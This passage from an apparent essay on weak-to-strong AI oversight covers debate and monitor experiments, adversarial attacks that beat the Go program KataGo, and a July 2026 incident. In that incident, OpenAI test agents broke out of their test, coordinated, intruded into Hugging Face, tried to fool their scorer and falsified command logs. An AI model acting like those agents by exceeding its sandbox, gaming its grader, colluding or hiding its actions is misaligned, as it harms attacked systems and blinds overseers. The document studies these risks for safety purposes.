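The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of only 274 points, so the figures for a gap of 400 assume that the straight lines continue beyond the models in the study without reaching a ceiling. This assumption matters most for code inspection. The 10.0% figure there depends on opponents continuing to improve steeply, but the strongest opponents in the study won only about half their games against the weakest inspectors. The researchers' blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, extends the lines further and puts the chance of success close to zero at a gap of about 1,000.

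A gap of 400 is also far larger than the gap between leading developers. The best OpenAI model in the study had a general rating only 21 points above Google's best. In a game that favours neither role, with slopes of 1, an overseer 21 points behind wins 47% of the time. If the game gives opponents a 300-point advantage at equal capability, the same overseer wins 14% of the time. If overseers have that advantage instead, it wins 83% of the time. When the second-best AI is this close to the best, its chance of winning therefore depends much more on which role the game favours than on the capability gap.

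The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, so the models are old by now. The researchers also told the models to deceive or escape, and a model following such an instruction may behave differently from one that has learned to deceive for its own ends. In the escape game, the models only had to describe their actions to a narrator, which is much easier than carrying out an escape.

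Chatbot Arena votes are a doubtful measure of general capability, because people may prefer an answer for its length or flattery. It's also unclear whether any single rating could measure general capability. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in chess, poker and Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia, between models available in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost 1,100 points behind it in chess, enough to lose nearly every game, yet made a profit at poker. If an overseer's skills are this uneven, testers have to measure it on the specific job they want it to do.

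### Newer models as judges

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production, so the evidence still comes from experiments. Several experiments since Engels and colleagues' work have tested parts of their account with newer models, but none fits success rates to a range of capability gaps as they did.

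Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a different form of debate. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The researchers compared this with a setup where only the proposer argues its case, and scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions.

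| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
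| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

In each of the first two pairs, the strong model solved about 9 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, but the critic helped only one of the judges. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problems. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The critics gave their own opinions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge could resist a critic trying to mislead it.

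In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of disputes about little-known scientific and technological subjects, and one side always argued for something false. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, people did no better afterwards.

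Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that could be chance. Carro and colleagues place humans and small open models furthest behind the debaters in capability, yet humans improved with debate and Gemma got worse. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers balanced the human group so that about half started with a false belief, while the models could already answer many of the questions correctly.

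Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI judges. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve its accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges on seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't help panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. On those uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they adopted one. These results support Drexler's case for a varied panel.

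### Detection and response

Two experiments on AI monitors gave different results on how much general capability helps. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), monitors of three sizes read the reasoning of models that researchers had trained to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Larger monitors caught more cheating, though one with 72 billion parameters was little better than one with 14 billion. More capable models were also harder to catch cheating, so capability helped both the monitors and the cheating models, as it helped both sides in Mafia.

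*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a detection task that a 20-line program can do perfectly. They scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible score. More capable models didn't do noticeably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a strong relationship between capability and score. Telling the models what to compare raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models tested both ways. Better instructions can therefore make up for some of an overseer's weakness without making it more capable in general.

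Detecting concealment may not be enough to protect anyone. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to sell another a used car for an asking price of $12,600. The seller was instructed to hide that the car would soon need a repair costing about $6,000. A monitor with only 2 billion parameters read the seller's messages and private reasoning and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, even though the largest sellers had at least 235 billion parameters.

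Less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning, because they couldn't use the warning to make a fair counter-offer. The small monitor could meet the second of the five conditions (noticing in time), but the buyer it was helping still failed the third (being able enough). The monitor could also read the stronger model's private reasoning, which a second-best AI from a rival company usually couldn't do.

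## Go programs that lose to weaker opponents

A weak player can beat a much stronger one by finding a mistake the stronger one makes reliably. The best evidence comes from Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, four games to one, and Go programs have improved a great deal since. Yet researchers have built programs that lose to human amateurs but beat the strongest Go programs.

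### An attacker that plays badly and wins

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead by playing out the most promising moves. The more positions it examines, the better it plays. It is about as good as one of Europe's top hundred players with no search, and much stronger than any human when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

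KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained their own program, the attacker, only in games against copies of KataGo that had stopped learning. The attacker started by playing randomly against an early, weak version, and moved on to a stronger one each time it won often enough. While choosing a move, it could see what KataGo's network would do in any position, but not the network's parameters. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

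Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing when the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

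They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different trick. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as an amateur would. But it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

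The second attacker also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Training the attacker took the equivalent of one graphics chip running for 2,223 days, or about six years. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of what it took to train KataGo, and a later estimate is 10%.

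Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and still won when the program started with nine extra stones.

Ordinary good play achieves much less. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). But he had studied the program for months and received a two-stone head start. Before the match, he said beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). Pelrine and Shin played different versions of KataGo, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a player who knows a program's flaw can evidently win without the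 head start that the world's best player would need.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets, while its worst-case strength is how well it does against an opponent built to beat it. Suppose a Go program misjudges one kind of position, which comes up in one of every 1,000 ordinary games, and loses whenever it does. Fixing the flaw would raise the program's average win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who watched 100 of its ordinary games would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the flaw. But an attacker that could steer every game into that position would always win.

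The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo predictions are badly wrong here because they rest on the assumption that such loops don't occur. A 97% win rate against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above it. If KataGo beats an amateur 99% of the time, it is about 800 points above the amateur. The amateur should therefore be about 1,400 points below the attacker and win about one game in 3,000 against it, but in fact the amateur usually wins.

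Even a program as strong as KataGo can have this problem, because self-play teaches a program mainly about positions it reaches when it plays itself. There were reasons to expect otherwise, since idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that loops become rarer as players get better.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains what the program probably missed. A group of stones is safe if it has two "eyes", enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of its four diagonal points the opponent controls. This rule can fail when a group forms a loop. Loops are rare in KataGo's practice games, so its network seems to apply patterns from ordinary groups to them. The exception can fool people too, but they usually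 understand it after a few examples.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the new version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

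Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was the method KataGo's developers had already been using for a year or more. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo.

The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network worked mostly on small areas, so it might have had trouble recognising a ring that stretched across the board. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the new program played at about the level of the best humans.

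New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

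The last figure is misleading because the transformer program had relatively little training and the attacker's total includes all the computation used for the original attacker. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less than three-quarters as much computation as the transformer's training.

All the attackers in the table used versions of the ring trick. Another attacker found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version. The program gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. That attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, but the trick worked less well with more search.

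The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program hardened over nine rounds in 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. The hardened program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the version of KataGo the researchers had started with. Hardening a second-best AI against unusual attacks might therefore make it weaker at everything else.

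Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist a known attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. But a defender also has to resist attacks it hasn't seen, and a single one that works is enough to beat it.

### Evidence since 2024

KataGo still has the ring flaw. In the Go Magic interview, David Wu says that after more training on the positions it used to get wrong, KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of them correctly. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because ring positions vary too much for any set of examples to cover them all.

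Better networks may help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined KataGo's kind of network with transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the original attacker's games, this cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. Since even KataGo's first repairs defeated the original attacker, the result doesn't show how the network would do against a new one. KataGo adopted a transformer design in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says the new design misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of it against attackers trained to beat it.

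There is less evidence about other superhuman systems. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to beat a private copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, in 65% of Go games. The copy searched 800 positions per move, which may or may not have made it superhuman. In much simpler games, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that trained attackers could exploit fixed programs, and that programs trained against such attackers became more robust. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method for finding situations in which a game-playing AI fails, one that doesn't require training an attacker.

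Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust AI, because an attacker has few possible moves and the programs are far above human level. They note that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them.

### Who could use such a flaw?

A second-best AI might stop the leading AI this way. Copies of a model share parameters, so a message that made one copy misjudge a threat might fool thousands of others. This could work even if the second-best AI were much less capable than the leader, just as the attacker beat KataGo despite being much worse at Go.

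A weak rogue AI could do the same to a strong defender. If a government put the most capable aligned AI in charge of protecting its power grid, a much less capable AI might still find an input that made the defender ignore an intrusion.

The attack on KataGo depended on conditions that either attacker might lack:

| What the Go attacker had | Second-best AI attacking a hidden leader | Weak rogue AI attacking a widely used defender |
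|---|---|---|
| A copy of its opponent to practise on | Only if someone releases or steals one | Yes if the defender is open-weight, otherwise limited access |
| An opponent that didn't change | Unlikely if the leader can retrain itself | Often, between updates |
| No cost for losing | Only in practice | Only in practice |
| Fixed rules and a clear winner | Rarely | For some tasks, such as breaking into a program |

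The rogue AI has the advantage in most rows because it can hide, while a defender has to be available for people to use it. The rogue AI could practise against an open-weight defender for months without anyone noticing.

Without a copy of the leader, the second-best AI would have to practise on something similar. The Go attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained on. Pelrine did better by understanding the trick and adapting it, and a second-best AI might be able to do the same. An older version of the leader could be a poor substitute. When Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against an early version of KataGo, it did badly against later ones.

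The leading AI could also learn from a failed attack. KataGo kept the same network no matter how many games it lost, and its developers took months to train a better one. A leading AI that noticed the attack might retrain itself within days or simply stop reading messages from its rival. The second-best AI would then need to find a new flaw, so its first success would have to do lasting damage. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could defend themselves by updating while an attacker is still learning to beat them, but they did not test this.

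Before the leading AI turns hostile, developers could let the second-best AI practise against a frozen copy of the leader on an isolated computer. They could then use any flaw it found to stop the leader in an emergency. They would have to repeat the search after every update, because the update might remove the flaw, and keep the flaw secret from the leader and from anyone who wanted to misuse it.

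A defender can also get help from a system that doesn't share its flaws, even a much weaker one. An amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could capture the small group inside the ring and save the game. But it is hard to know when to step in, because KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning gives almost no warning.

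## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the agents with the help of language models and cut them off. It used an AI weaker than the agents to work out what they had done. No person directed the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

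In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work for customers in order to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release.

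### Dates and damage

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in OpenAI's test reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
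| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The times on 9 and 13 July come from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. By that timeline, the attack lasted four and a half days, including the time before the agents entered Hugging Face. They spent about two and a half days inside the company's network, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. This fits co-founder Thomas Wolf's statement, reported by Reuters, that the attack started on 11 July.

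Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's workers, the units that process datasets, they gained administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read an internal database. Hugging Face found no changes to the database and no tampering with the public models, datasets and software that its users download.

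Accounts of what happened to customers' data differ. On 16 July Hugging Face had not finished checking. The Cloud Security Alliance's report of 27 July mentioned three partial datasets, while Hugging Face's timeline, published the same day, gave five. An article for the security training organisation SANS said that no user data was taken. That can't be quite right, because OpenAI later reported that its agents had downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Five is the best available figure because it comes from the company's own detailed investigation. All five datasets seem to have contained material from tests of hacking ability, which the agents were looking for.

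Recovery was a much bigger job than one would expect from the stolen files. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register. The agents had left test code throughout the company's systems, and much of it looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Where staff couldn't tell test code from a rootkit, they rebuilt the system. They also replaced passwords, access tokens and encryption keys, including some that the agents might never have seen.

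### Catching the intruders and investigating them

Hugging Face used AI for two separate jobs. Its monitoring system collects signs of unusual activity, and language models sort real warnings from routine activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the intrusion by connecting several signals that meant little by themselves.

But the system didn't mark the alert as critical, so it didn't immediately page the staff on call. Hugging Face said it lost valuable time as a result. The agents had entered on a Saturday, and the following Thursday the company announced that it had detected and responded to them "earlier this week". This suggests that the response began on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

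Security staff then stopped the attack by shutting down the service through which the agents had entered and cutting off their access to the internal network. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also reports that the security team cut network access, and that the agents' last action came afterward.

The second job was to find out what the agents had done. For this, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that trailed the best closed models by several months in AISI's hacking tests. Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The model helped staff put the events in order, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. It also helped decode most of the material the agents had encrypted.

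Some press accounts confuse these jobs. According to the headline of Forlini's (2026) article in Fortune, Hugging Face turned to Chinese AI "to fend off" the attack. The Next Web's *An AI agent hacked Hugging Face. Another AI caught it* is more accurate, provided that readers don't take the second AI to be GLM-5.2. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with forensic analysis and does not claim that the model detected the agents, blocked them or cut their access.

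The order of events also suggests that GLM-5.2 acted as an investigator. Hugging Face based its reconstruction partly on agent logs that it recovered from another company's system while it was working to stop the intrusion, so the full analysis can't have come before the defenders began to act. The SANS article says responders switched to GLM-5.2 in the middle of the incident, but security staff count the clean-up as part of an incident. Early results from the model may have helped them decide which credentials to cancel, which would have helped contain the damage but wouldn't show that the model stopped anything.

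By Hugging Face's own estimate, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This is plausible, because at one minute per event, 17,000 events would take one person about 283 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks, and a team of ten most of a week. The detailed timeline didn't appear until 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended, so people still had a lot to do after the model's first pass.

### Refusals

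Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after first trying leading commercial models through their developers' online services. To analyse the attack, it had to send those models large numbers of real attack commands. The developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The attacking agents were running without such filters.

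Running GLM-5.2 locally had a second advantage. The records contained working credentials, and none of them left Hugging Face's own systems.

Hugging Face advises choosing and testing, before an attack happens, a capable model that can run on local hardware. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the SANS article and helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's report, gives the same advice and warns against relying on a process for requesting exceptions. The speed of this attack supports his warning. If a developer takes a day to approve an exception, agents that need 13 hours to gain administrative access will already have it.

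Defenders' access to leading models has since improved, at least formally. In July, SC Media reported, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their most capable hacking models only through programmes for approved defenders. OpenAI added the Daybreak tiers in August, and Anthropic began taking applications from security professionals in October. A company in Hugging Face's position would now have a better chance of getting help from a leading model if it had applied beforehand.

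It would still have to send its records to another company's servers. In this case that might have meant asking OpenAI's model to interpret an attack by OpenAI's agents, when neither company knew whose agents they were. Nothing suggests the model would have lied about them. But a defender that doesn't know who is attacking has good reason to keep models from more than one developer, including at least one it can run itself.

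### How the agents worked together

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

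OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. Much of their work on the board went into finding a way to fool the scorer.

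Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did to its systems, concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' private reasoning and found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution to steal. OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to evade, so their first method of cheating would have worked.

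Agents exchanged tips, but they also organised work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteer's own task but would teach the group something. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one judged the attack malicious and did not take part.

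This provides little evidence about how rival AIs with different aims would behave, though it seems to strongly support Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs will side with each other. The agents ran on two models from the same developer, and OpenAI found that the research model had learned to use improvised channels during its training. The agents also shared a goal. A trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would have worked just as well for the rest, so they had nothing to divide and didn't need the promises that rivals rely on when they bargain. An agent that had already spoiled its own chances lost little by sacrificing itself. Copies with a common goal count as a single AI, so the board is an example of one AI coordinating with itself.

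A better test would give the agents conflicting goals, or reward one of them for reporting the others. Drexler's method of preventing collusion requires isolation, and the incident does show how quickly a developer can lose it. Over 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message.

The investigation has limits. OpenAI set its scope, could remove unpublished information from the report, and excluded what the agents did after 13 July. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They describe it as often unreliable. For example, one search for falsified records missed a case they knew about.

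That search still found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the researchers were using transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The fakes they noticed were small tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but they couldn't rule out better ones that they had missed.

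### Protection under the five conditions

The incident didn't test whether a second-best AI would want to protect people. GLM-5.2 did what Hugging Face's staff asked, and it had nothing to gain by doing otherwise. It also read a lot of text written by the attacking agents, and Yudkowsky thinks one AI could offer another a deal through that kind of channel. But these agents were writing for each other and for the scorer, and had no reason to expect that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would read their text.

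Hugging Face noticed the attack in time to limit it, but not to prevent serious access. OpenAI did much worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in the same test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and restarted its cyber tests two days later.

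OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when it contacted Hugging Face to have some exposed credentials cancelled and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's alarms worked in May, June and July, but OpenAI did not act on them strongly enough, and a more capable monitor would not have fixed that.

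GLM-5.2 was capable enough to read the records of the attack. Reading the records of a finished attack doesn't require an AI to outsmart the attacker, who can no longer respond. The agents also made the work easier by leaving behind some of their encryption keys, which a more careful attacker would not do.

It is harder to say whether the defenders could have won a longer fight. Some of their barriers held without any AI. Hugging Face's main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and two attempts to enter it failed. Other controls stopped the agents from using a change to the company's code to collect more credentials. But the attack was also weakening on its own. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and the researchers don't know why. Hugging Face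 cut off the rest more than a day later.

Unlike the commercial models, GLM-5.2 met the fourth condition, being free and equipped to act, because Hugging Face had the model's parameters and the hardware to run it. A smaller company might have had neither. Hugging Face could act only on its own systems, so it could shut the agents out but not switch them off, and they went on attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI stopped the test only after the agents gained extensive control there on 19 July. It shut down the research model completely on 25 July.

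In some of its products, OpenAI also uses a second model to review risky actions before an agent can take them, but it wasn't using this reviewer during the incident. When OpenAI later tested it on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The result is preliminary and comes from the company whose safeguards had failed, and the agents had not been trying to get past a reviewer. Still, it suggests that a reviewer inside OpenAI could have raised the alarm before the agents reached Hugging Face, though someone would have had to be ready to respond.

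The agents were trying to pass a test, not take over anything, so people's survival was never in question. They read a database that they might have been able to damage. An AI that wanted to do harm could have used the same access to destroy data, or stayed quiet and waited. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity against Hugging Face to the loss of so many agents on 12 July and to the agents finding nothing that would help trick the scorer. Hugging Face recovered by rebuilding from clean copies, which works even against a much more capable intruder, but only if the intruder hasn't reached the copies first.
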